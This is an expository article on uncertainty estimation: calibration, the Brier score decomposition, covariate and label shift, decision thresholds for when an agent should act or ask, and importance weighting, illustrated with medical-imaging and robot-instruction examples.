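# Uncertainty Estimates on Unfamiliar Inputs: Calibration under Covariate Shift and Nonstationarity

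## Predictive distributions, calibration and the kinds of distribution shift

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning attaches probabilities to a model's predictions, so that people who rely on a prediction can allow for the chance that it is wrong. The field took much of its vocabulary from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts in 1950 and Allan Murphy split that score into parts in 1973. Engineers now apply the same tools to image classifiers, robots and language models. They usually check the probabilities on data that resemble the training data, but a model in use eventually receives inputs that do not. Judging the probabilities on those inputs requires defining what makes a probability good and distinguishing the ways inputs can differ from the training data.

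### From one answer to a distribution

Suppose a classifier uses a retinal scan to predict whether a patient's retina is diseased. A point prediction is a single best guess, such as "healthy". A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome, such as 70% healthy and 30% diseased. For an input $x$, the model outputs a probability $\hat p(y \mid x)$ for each outcome $y$, and these probabilities sum to one.

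Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use a medical example to show what a point prediction leaves out. A doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, but a classifier that returns only its best guess would call both healthy. The 30% may reflect both chance in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty) and limited training data (epistemic uncertainty), which the predictive distribution combines.

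### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with frequencies: of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, about 80% show disease. For classifiers with many classes, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration through the top answer. Write $\hat Y$ for the class the model ranks highest and $\hat P$ for the probability it gives that class, its confidence. Perfect calibration means

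$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes calibration of the top prediction alone as a weaker and more practical condition than calibration of the whole distribution. A classifier that grades disease on a five-point scale could give its top grade 80% probability and be right 80% of the time, but still divide the other 20% inaccurately among the remaining grades.

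A reliability diagram makes calibration visible. The horizontal axis shows confidence and the vertical axis shows the share of predictions that turned out correct. The analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and draws one bar per bin. For a calibrated model the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. Bars that stop short of it mean overconfidence, and bars that rise above it mean underconfidence. Here are 1,000 invented predictions from an overconfident two-class model:

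| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 61% | 4 |
| 70–80% | 150 | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 86% | 76% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 450 | 97% | 88% | 9 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ has accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and average confidence $\text{conf}(B_m)$,

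$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The table gives an ECE of 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. Weighting by bin size matters because the bins hold different numbers of predictions, which the diagram's bars don't show. Here, nearly half the predictions are in the top bin. Binning can also make the ECE too low, because the errors of overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel.

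### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a forecaster gives every patient a 10% chance of having it. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its forecasts don't help decide whom to treat because they are the same for everyone. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that the ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a trivial forecast can achieve the best possible value.

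A proper scoring rule is a score that is best in expectation when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The Brier score is the standard example. For $N$ forecasts $p_n$ of an event, with $y_n = 1$ if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2,$$

and lower is better. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 10% or of 50% scores 0.25, so shading the number in either direction costs the forecaster. The log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper and punishes confident errors much more severely.

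Murphy's decomposition separates calibration from the power to tell cases apart. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives a derivation in two steps. Let $F$ be the forecast, $Y$ the outcome, and $E[Y \mid F]$ the frequency of the event among cases that received forecast $F$. The squared error first splits into the scatter of outcomes around that frequency and the distance between the frequency and the forecast:

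$$E[(F-Y)^2] = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid F)] + E\bigl[(F - E[Y \mid F])^2\bigr].$$

The law of total variance then replaces the first term on the right with $\text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}(E[Y \mid F])$, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid F])}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[(F - E[Y \mid F])^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

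Uncertainty equals $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the event's base rate, so the forecasts don't affect it. Resolution measures how much the event's frequency varies across forecast values. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, zero is the best score.

At the clinic, uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For the forecaster who always states 10%, the resolution and reliability terms are both zero, so the score is 0.09. A model might instead give 800 of 1,000 patients a 2.5% chance and the other 200 a 40% chance, with both figures accurate. Both forecasters are then perfectly calibrated and have an ECE of 0, but the model's resolution is 0.0225, which lowers its score to 0.0675.

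A model's forecasts can also have resolution and still score worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an artificial example in which the probability of an event is 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster gives the correct probability in every case except the last, where it forecasts 100%. Uncertainty is 0.21, resolution about 0.029 and reliability about 0.034, so the Brier score is roughly 0.215, worse than the 0.21 from a constant forecast of 30%. Replacing the 100% forecast with 55% would lower the score to about 0.181.

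That repair is possible because the forecasts already separated the right cases. In their work on verifying weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert observe that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, but matching forecasts to observed frequencies cannot add resolution. Resolution also ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who announces 0% whenever the event will happen and 100% whenever it will not. Resolution is then the highest possible, while reliability and the Brier score both take their worst value of 1. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the same three-part split for proper scores in general, not just squared error.

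### How the data can change

The definition of calibration contains a probability taken over inputs and outcomes together. Calibration is therefore a property of a model and a population jointly, and a model whose parameters never change can lose it when the population does. To describe such changes, write the distribution of the data as

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ describes which inputs occur and $p(y \mid x)$ how outcomes depend on them. Distribution shift is any difference between this joint distribution in training and in use.

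Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognize cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons, which look different but are labeled by the same rule.

Under label shift, the outcome frequencies $p(y)$ change, while $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier that is trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and is still in use during a January outbreak. Pneumonia causes the same symptoms in both months, but by Bayes' rule, a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have it in January. If 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients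 cough, a coughing patient has a 0.9% chance of pneumonia at a prevalence of 0.1%, and a 32% chance at a prevalence of 5%. At the higher prevalence, a model calibrated in August would understate the risk for coughing patients by a factor of about 36.

Label shift normally changes $p(y \mid x)$ as well as $p(y)$. The exception is when the input fully determines the label, in which case covariate shift and label shift can both hold. The choice between the two assumptions depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Diseases cause symptoms, so a change in how common a disease is suggests label shift. Covariate shift is more plausible when the input causes the outcome.

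Concept drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$ over time. Dive into Deep Learning gives diagnostic criteria for mental illness as one example. After the criteria are revised, the same patient with the same history may receive a different label. By this definition, an outbreak that causes label shift is also a form of concept drift, but it is unusually tractable because the change in prevalence accounts for the whole change in $p(y \mid x)$. No single quantity does this for a revision of diagnostic criteria.

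Nonstationarity, the broadest of these terms, covers any change over time in the process that generates the data, whether gradual or abrupt and whichever factor changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recorded an abrupt change. A model that warns of sepsis raised alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. If the software stayed the same, the inputs must have changed. The alert counts don't show whether the relationship between those inputs and sepsis also changed.

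### A hard case: new scanner, sicker patients

Distribution shifts seldom occur one at a time. A hospital might install a new scanner, which changes the look of every image, just as it begins to take in sicker patients. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) discuss a similar case in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, in which a brain-tumour model is trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different mix of ages.

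A toy calculation shows what happens to $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose the only feature is whether a bright spot appears on the image. With the old scanner, a spot appears in 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. The new scanner produces artefacts, so a spot appears in 30% of healthy patients, while the rate in diseased patients stays at 80%. At the same time, the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 30%.

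| Situation | Chance of disease if spot | Chance of disease if no spot |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, 10% diseased | 47% | 2.4% |
| New scanner, 10% diseased | 23% | 3.1% |
| Old scanner, 30% diseased | 77% | 8.7% |
| New scanner, 30% diseased | 53% | 10.9% |

When both changes happen together, the result is neither covariate shift, because the chance of disease given the image has changed, nor label shift, because images of healthy patients now look different. For images with a spot, the two changes nearly cancel, so a model that still reports 47% would seem almost right, but for images without a spot, the old estimate of 2.4% is less than a quarter of the true probability.

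Published taxonomies disagree about how to classify a change of scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in both scanners and patient populations under covariate shift. Castro and colleagues separate the two by adding a variable $Z$, the patient's true anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. A new scanner then changes $p(x \mid z)$, which they call acquisition shift. The second row of the table supports their separation, since changing only the scanner cut the probability of disease given a spot from 47% to 23%. Calling a scanner change covariate shift is safe only if the probability of disease given any image pattern stays the same.

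"Sicker" is also ambiguous. If more patients have the disease but it looks the same, the change is label shift. If the disease is more advanced, it looks different, so $p(x \mid y)$ changes too. The type of shift also depends on where the label comes from. A laboratory result reflects the disease that caused the image, so Castro and colleagues would treat a change in prevalence as label shift. A radiologist's tumour outline is caused by the image, so for that task a new patient population amounts to covariate shift.

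The right remedy depends on the type of shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, call the combined case a mixed shift. They note that light recalibration can often correct for a change in prevalence, but warn that it may badly damage calibration if the images have changed instead.

### Unusual, unsure and wrong

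People often conflate three claims about a prediction. The claim that the input is unusual concerns $p(x)$. It means that the training distribution would rarely or never produce this input, which makes the input out-of-distribution (OOD) in the common sense of the term. The claim that the model is unsure concerns $\hat p(y \mid x)$ and means that the predictive distribution spreads its probability over several outcomes. The claim that the model is wrong depends on what actually happens, and can mean either that the top answer is false or that the probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. One case of disease after a 30% forecast is not by itself evidence of such a mismatch, because disease should follow three in ten of these forecasts.

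Predictions can be confident even when the input is unlike the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on images from Not-MNIST, a dataset that contains no digits. Most of the methods they tried still returned confident predictions. Rudner and Toner explain part of the reason with the example of a postcode reader that scans a squashed bug. It has no output for "none of the above", and its scores for the ten digits must still sum to one. A model's outputs can also fail to reveal a shift across a whole batch of data. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays, a test that compared the classifier's outputs before and after detected fewer than 5% of the shifts. Conversely, an uncertain prediction can be correct for a typical input. If the training data contain thousands of scans similar to a borderline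 one, and half of those patients were ill, the correct forecast is 50%.

An unusual input does not guarantee an error, since a classifier that has seen only photographs may still label a cartoon cat correctly. Errors on familiar inputs are harder to catch. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical case in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight without any change to the pictures. The classifier would then mislabel all of these pictures, and detecting the errors would require new labels because the inputs would look the same as before.

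Even without distribution shift, a model can be confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using test images of the kind it had trained on. Its average confidence was well above its accuracy, so it was often confident in wrong answers. A model that gives 40% probability to the correct class and 30% to each of two others is unsure, but its best guess is right.

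## The argument that predictive distributions matter more on unfamiliar inputs

A confident error does little harm if a person checks the prediction before anything happens. An agent, meaning a system that acts on its own predictions, removes that check. The argument that agents need good predictive distributions most on unfamiliar inputs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents meet inputs that their training data did not cover.
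2. Their accuracy on those inputs is usually lower, and it is unknown.
3. The right action depends on the probability of error.
4. An agent therefore needs a probability of error that stays truthful on unfamiliar inputs.

A 2016 research agenda on accidents in machine learning describes the problem in similar terms. Developers train a model on one distribution with plenty of labeled data, then deploy it on another with few labels or none. The model should often perform well there, and it should recognize when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. One of the agenda's examples is an agent controlling a power grid that wrongly but confidently infers that a region urgently needs more power, and overloads the grid. Another is a medical classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no doctor looks at the case.

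### Unfamiliar inputs and unknown accuracy

Collecting more training data reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs but does not eliminate them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with stop signs. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer. Each variant is rare, but a car that misreads one can crash. At the time, models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed in rare road situations.

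Accuracy tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs because training minimizes the average loss on the training distribution, and the resulting parameters may not suit other distributions. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a drop in performance as the expected result of a shift. The size of the drop is harder to establish because developers usually estimate accuracy on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the training distribution. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) notes that this estimate is no longer valid under distribution shift. Replacing it requires new labels, which are slow and expensive to collect, especially if the data keep changing.

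Accuracy can also rise on unfamiliar inputs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, tested language models that classify instructions to a robot as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Their accuracy was 82% to 95% on household instructions and 93% to 99% in two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, where the instructions happened to be easier. The argument still holds in such cases because it rests mainly on the accuracy being unknown. Until someone labeled the new instructions, a developer could not tell whether the models would do better or worse on them.

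### When to act and when to ask

Suppose an agent can either act or ask a person first. Acting earns 1 point if the agent's prediction is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. Asking earns nothing either way. If the prediction has probability $p$ of being right, acting earns on average

$$p - 20(1-p) = 21p - 20,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 20/21, or about 95.2%. More generally, if a success earns $g$ and a mistake costs $l$, the agent should act only when $p > l/(g+l)$.

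Suppose the agent reports a 98% chance of being right. If that figure is accurate, acting earns 0.58 points on average. If the agent is right only 80% of the time when it reports 98% on novel inputs, acting loses 3.2 points on average. The agent acts in both cases because it has only the reported figure to base its decision on. Over 100 such novel inputs, its reported probabilities imply an expected gain of 58 points, but its actual expected loss is 320.

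Smaller errors in the probability may not matter. If the agent reports 98% and the truth is 96%, acting earns only 0.16 points but is still the right choice. If it reports 80% and the truth is 60%, it asks, which is also right. An error leads to the wrong choice only when the reported probability and the true one are on opposite sides of the threshold.

The same calculation appears in proposals for grading language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds $t$. Setting $t$ to 20/21 gives a penalty of 20. Most current tests give wrong answers and blanks the same score, which puts the threshold at zero and makes guessing worthwhile however unsure the model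 is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the penalty and warns that the rule rewards a model for abstaining at the right times but does not ensure that the model correctly estimates its own chance of success.

Asking usually carries a penalty too. Derner sets the penalty at 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, and 1 for asking needlessly about a clear one. If an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise unsafe, the robot should execute it when $20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 18/19 (94.7%). If the instruction might be ambiguous instead of unsafe, the penalty is only 5 for executing it by mistake and zero for asking about it, so the threshold falls to 5/6. These thresholds depend only on the penalties, so they stay the same in a new setting, and the robot only has to re-estimate the probability.

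An agent needs a truthful probability to choose the right action, but it must also act on that probability, and language-model agents sometimes do not. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence moved agents' stated probabilities by 3 points and their decisions by 48. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found that models also differ markedly in the thresholds implied by their choices.

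### What an average error rate can replace

On familiar inputs, a developer can partly replace the predictive distribution with the agent's measured accuracy. Suppose 90% of the inputs are easy and the agent is always right about them, while 10% are hard and it is right about 80% of those. In testing, the developer measures an overall accuracy of 98%. The developer can then let the agent act every time, without using any probabilities, and earn 0.58 points per input. If the agent had probabilities that separated the easy inputs from the hard ones, it could ask about the hard ones and earn 0.90 points per input.

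On novel inputs, the mix may be different:

| Share of hard inputs | Overall accuracy | Points per input if the agent always acts | Points per input if it asks about hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 95% | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 90% | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 80% | −3.20 | 0.00 |

Always acting loses points once more than about 24% of inputs are hard, and the original test result can't be used to detect this change. An agent that can tell hard inputs from easy ones never loses points, even if nobody knows the new mix. In this sense, predictive distributions matter more on unfamiliar inputs, because the average that could partly stand in for them no longer applies.

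The last column assumes, however, that the agent's probabilities are still right for each kind of input. If a hard input is of a kind absent from training, the agent may be as confident as it would be on an easy one.

### What calibration guarantees to a decision maker

If predictions are calibrated, a person who acts on them alone can do no better than to treat each one as the true probability. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states this as a theorem, and *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that it holds for every loss function, so the forecaster does not need to know what the person wants. Someone with other information, such as a doctor who has also examined the patient, may have good reason to depart from the prediction.

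With many classes, calibrating the whole distribution takes too much data. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, point out that the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of classes. Their alternative, decision calibration, requires only that the predictions give the correct average loss for the decisions people will base on them. Let $\ell(y, a)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $\delta$ be a rule that turns a predictive distribution into an action. The predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions if

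$$E\bigl[\ell(\tilde Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\bigr] = E\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\bigr]$$

for every loss function in the set and every rule that is optimal for some loss function in the set with the same available actions. Here $\tilde Y$ is an imaginary outcome that follows the predicted probabilities, and $Y$ is the real outcome. A decision maker can compute the left side in advance. The right side is the loss that actually follows.

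Decision makers are then guaranteed that they cannot reduce their average loss by using the decision rule for another loss function in the set, and that the average loss they compute in advance is correct. The agent that reports 98% and is right 80% of the time has neither guarantee. It would do better with the rule of a more cautious agent that acts only above 99%, and its forecast of 0.58 points per input is 3.78 points too high.

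Calibration of the top answer is enough for choosing between acting and asking. Zhao and colleagues prove that this form of calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for tasks in which a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a fixed loss between 0 and 1. The agent's payoffs fit this pattern, because subtracting each from 1 and dividing by 21 gives losses of 0, 1 and 1/21.

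Calibrating the probability of the top answer is not enough when some errors do more harm than others. Missing a melanoma, for example, is worse than treating a harmless mole. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to sort images of skin lesions into seven categories, with about 90% accuracy, and simulated a hospital that used the network's probabilities to decide whom to treat. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss it would have predicted from those probabilities.

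Their correction groups predictions by the action they would lead to and measures the average error of the probabilities in each group. It then shifts the predictions to remove that error, and repeats this with whichever grouping has the largest remaining error. After the correction, the predicted loss almost matched the true loss. However, the images used for the correction and the test came from the same dataset. Both sides of the equation above are averages over one population, so the guarantee no longer applies if the population changes.

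Other guarantees do not require the future to resemble the past. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, consider a forecaster who predicts a yes-or-no event each day for users whose aims are unknown, where an adversary may choose the outcomes. They show that a forecaster who optimizes only the Brier score can leave some users with high regret, meaning they would have done much better with a constant forecast of the base rate. Calibrated forecasts protect every user from this in the long run. U-calibration, a weaker property that requires low regret under every bounded proper scoring rule, also protects every user, and a forecaster can achieve it faster.

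A user might also want assurance against swap regret, the amount they could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as asking whenever they would have acted. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) notes that U-calibration is not designed to give this stricter guarantee. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows that decision calibration does give it, by proving an upper bound on swap regret proportional to the decision calibration error.

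The forecaster in *U-Calibration* learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and the guarantee applies to the average over many days. An agent that sees an unfamiliar input once, and may never learn whether it was right, has no comparable guarantee.

### Whether better models would remove the need

If models generalized well enough, they might be accurate enough on unfamiliar inputs to act on their predictions without considering uncertainty. Some evidence supports this hope. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger training corpora tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on out-of-distribution data.

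Better generalization weakens the argument for predictive distributions most when mistakes do little harm. If a correct action gains one point and a mistake loses one, an agent that always acts comes out ahead on average once its accuracy exceeds 50%. If a mistake loses 20 points, raising accuracy on novel inputs from 80% to 94% still leaves that agent losing an average of 0.26 points per input. If a mistake loses 200 points, the threshold rises to 99.5%. The developer must also know that accuracy has passed the threshold, which requires a measurement that is missing for novel inputs.

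### Caution without probabilities

A designer might instead ignore probabilities and have the agent take a safe action whenever it is in doubt. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, describe the extreme version, a policy that ignores the forecast and prepares for the worst outcome. In the example above, an agent following that policy always asks. It never loses points, but it misses the 0.90 points per input that a well-informed agent could earn. Some situations also have no safe action. If a region is short of power, a grid controller that does nothing may cause a blackout.

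Milder forms of caution can also hurt performance. Derner fitted several rules on household instructions and then used them unchanged in the new settings. One rule used only a vote among ten answers from the same model. When all ten of Gemma 4's answers agreed that a household instruction was clear, they were wrong in 38 of 199 cases, so it was defensible for the rule to ask every time. In the new settings, all 42 such votes were right, but the rule still asked about every one. Its average loss was 0.271 per instruction, compared with 0.094 for prompting the model to choose an action. A rule that also used the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk avoided most of the needless questions.

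Less extreme cautious policies still need probabilities, but they can use a range. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) gives an example in which a wrong decision has a loss of 100 and deferring has a loss of 45. A model assigns 40% to "true" and 23.3% to "false", and leaves the rest unresolved. Splitting the unresolved part in proportion to those two values gives "true" a probability of 63%, which is high enough to act on. A cautious decision maker instead considers every probability of "true" from 40% to 76.7%. The worst-case expected loss is then 60 for acting on "true" and 76.7 for acting on "false", so deferring is best.

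Kiyani and colleagues generalize this approach. Their rule selects the policy with the best worst-case performance across all outcome probabilities consistent with the forecasts' calibration guarantee. If the forecasts are decision-calibrated, that policy is to trust them. With a weaker guarantee, the policy hedges against errors in the forecasts. In tests on two regression datasets, the rule did better than trusting the forecasts when the distribution shifted, and only slightly worse when it did not. However, the shifts in those tests preserved the calibration guarantee, so the results do not show how to act when the guarantee fails.

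### Averages and single cases

Calibration is a property of averages, so Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot use it to promise any individual patient a low expected loss. This objection is less serious for an agent that makes many similar decisions, because its designer wants a policy that does well on average.

The choice of cases to average over creates a larger problem. Suppose the agent that is always right about easy inputs and right about 80% of hard ones reports 98% for every input. If 10% of the inputs are hard, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but it still loses 3.2 points on each hard input. If the hard inputs are also the novel ones, good overall calibration hides the failure at issue here.

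Probabilities must therefore be calibrated on unfamiliar inputs as a group, not just on all inputs together. This is a stricter requirement, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge. Multicalibration extends calibration to many overlapping groups, but it needs labeled examples from each group, and there are none for novel inputs.

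### What unlabeled inputs cannot reveal

The most serious objection is that correct probabilities on unfamiliar inputs may be impossible to obtain. Garg and colleagues prove that knowing the whole training distribution and the exact distribution of new inputs is not enough, in general, to determine a classifier's accuracy on those inputs. Determining it also requires assumptions strong enough to fix $p(y \mid x)$ in the new setting.

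In the scanner example, 10% of patients have the disease, the old scanner shows a spot on 17% of images, and 47% of patients with a spot have the disease. Suppose the share of images with a spot rises to 31%. Under covariate shift, the chance of disease given a spot is still 47%. Under label shift, the share of diseased patients must have risen to 30%, and the chance is 77%. If the scanner has instead begun to produce false spots in healthy patients, the chance is 26%. All three explanations fit the same unlabeled images, so the covariate shift assumption cannot be tested without labels, though domain knowledge may favor one explanation.

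An agent doesn't always need an exact probability. To choose correctly between acting and asking, it only needs to report an estimate on the same side of 95.2% as the true probability. The 2016 agenda makes a similar point about estimating error rates: if the new data look completely different from the training data, a system may be unable to predict accurately but still able to report that its risk of error is high.

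This helps only when the inputs look different. If $p(y \mid x)$ changes but the inputs do not, the agent needs new labels, and even those may arrive too late. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they can meet a target for precision, the share of their answers that are correct. After a moderate change of this kind, new labels restored precision to 91%, but only by roughly halving the share of inputs the system answered. After a change twice as severe, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of a shift half the size of the moderate one within 2,000 probes.

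## Covariate shift: why calibration does not carry over, and what reweighting can restore

Covariate shift can break a model's calibration even though it leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. The accuracy at a given confidence level is an average over all the inputs that receive that confidence, so it can change when some kinds of input become more or less common.

### Calibration as an average over inputs

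Suppose a classifier reports 80% confidence on every input, and it correctly classifies 90% of the inputs in group A and 50% of those in group B. If three quarters of the inputs come from group A, its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, so it is calibrated. If the proportions reverse, its overall accuracy falls to 60% and it is overconfident by 20 points, even though its accuracy within each group has not changed.

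To put this generally, let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence on input $x$ and $a(x)$ the true probability that its top answer is right. Covariate shift does not affect $a(x)$. The accuracy among inputs with confidence $s$ is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c(X) = s) = E[a(X) \mid c(X) = s].$$

The expectation weights each input by how often it occurs, so a new $p(x)$ can change it.

Calibration cannot break in this way if the model gives the true $p(y \mid x)$ for every input. Then $a(x) = s$ for every input with confidence $s$, so the average of $a(x)$ over those inputs is $s$ whatever the mix. A classifier that reported 90% on group A and 50% on group B would stay calibrated at any proportion of the two. This condition is hard to meet because the probabilities must be correct even for inputs that were rare or absent in training.

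Calibration can also carry over under a weaker condition. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the outcome frequencies at a model's scores stay the same if and only if, for each score, the inputs that receive it have the same average true probability in both populations. In their example, a single feature $x$ follows a bell curve centered at −0.5 in training and at 0.5 in use. The model gives one class a probability of $1 - x^2/4$, while the true probability is $1 - |x|/2$. Both formulas give the same value for $x$ and $-x$, and the new distribution is the mirror image of the old one, so the condition holds. The model is miscalibrated, since it gives 75% at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ when the true probability is 50%, but the shift does not make the miscalibration worse.

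### Importance weighting

If $p(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, labeled examples from the old population can show how a model would perform on the new one. Write $p_0(x)$ for the old input distribution and $p^*(x)$ for the new one. For any loss $\ell(x, y)$, such as the squared error of a forecast,

$$E_*[\ell(X,Y)] = \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,p^*(x)\,dx = \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,p_0(x)\,dx = E_0[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)],$$

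where $w(x) = p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ is the importance weight. An input that has become three times as common counts three times as much.

In the group example, the weights are 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for group A and 0.75/0.25 = 3 for group B. The weighted accuracy is 0.75 × 1/3 × 90% + 0.25 × 3 × 50% = 60%, which is correct for the new mix. A developer could therefore lower the reported confidence to 60% without any new labels. The classifier would be calibrated again, but its confidence would be 30 points too low on group A and 10 points too high on group B. To give the two groups different confidences, the developer would have to change the model itself.

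Developers can use the same weights in training. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that whether this helps depends on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that its family does not contain the true process. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, fits best where the data are densest, so the best line changes when the inputs move. For a misspecified model, the density ratio $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ is the best weight as the sample grows. If the family contains the true process, ordinary unweighted fitting is best in large samples. With moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two, and Shimodaira chose them with an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss.

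The density ratio is usually unknown, but unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate it. One method is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If this classifier gives input $x$ a probability $d(x)$ of being new, then $d(x)/(1-d(x))$ estimates $w(x)$ up to a constant factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

### The cost of reweighting

Reweighting makes some examples count for more than others, so the estimate behaves as if it came from a smaller sample. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

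$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

With 75 labeled examples from group A and 25 from group B, the weights of 1/3 and 3 give an effective sample size of about 43. The 25 examples from group B carry three quarters of the total weight.

The loss grows quickly with the size of the shift. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with variance 1, and its mean moves from 0 to $m$. Then $w(x) = \exp(mx - m^2/2)$. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

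$$E_0[w(X)^2] = E_0[\exp(2mX - m^2)] = \exp(2m^2 - m^2) = \exp(m^2).$$

The effective share of a large sample is therefore about $\exp(-m^2)$:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Average squared weight | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 78% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 37% |
| 2 | 54.6 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.012% |

If one feature shifts by three standard deviations, 10,000 labeled examples are worth about one after reweighting. Small shifts in many features can have the same effect. If each of 100 independent features moves by 0.3 standard deviations, the squared shifts add up to 9, the same as for one feature that moves by 3. A change in spread can be worse. If the mean stays at 0 but the variance rises from 1 to 2 or more, the average squared weight is infinite.

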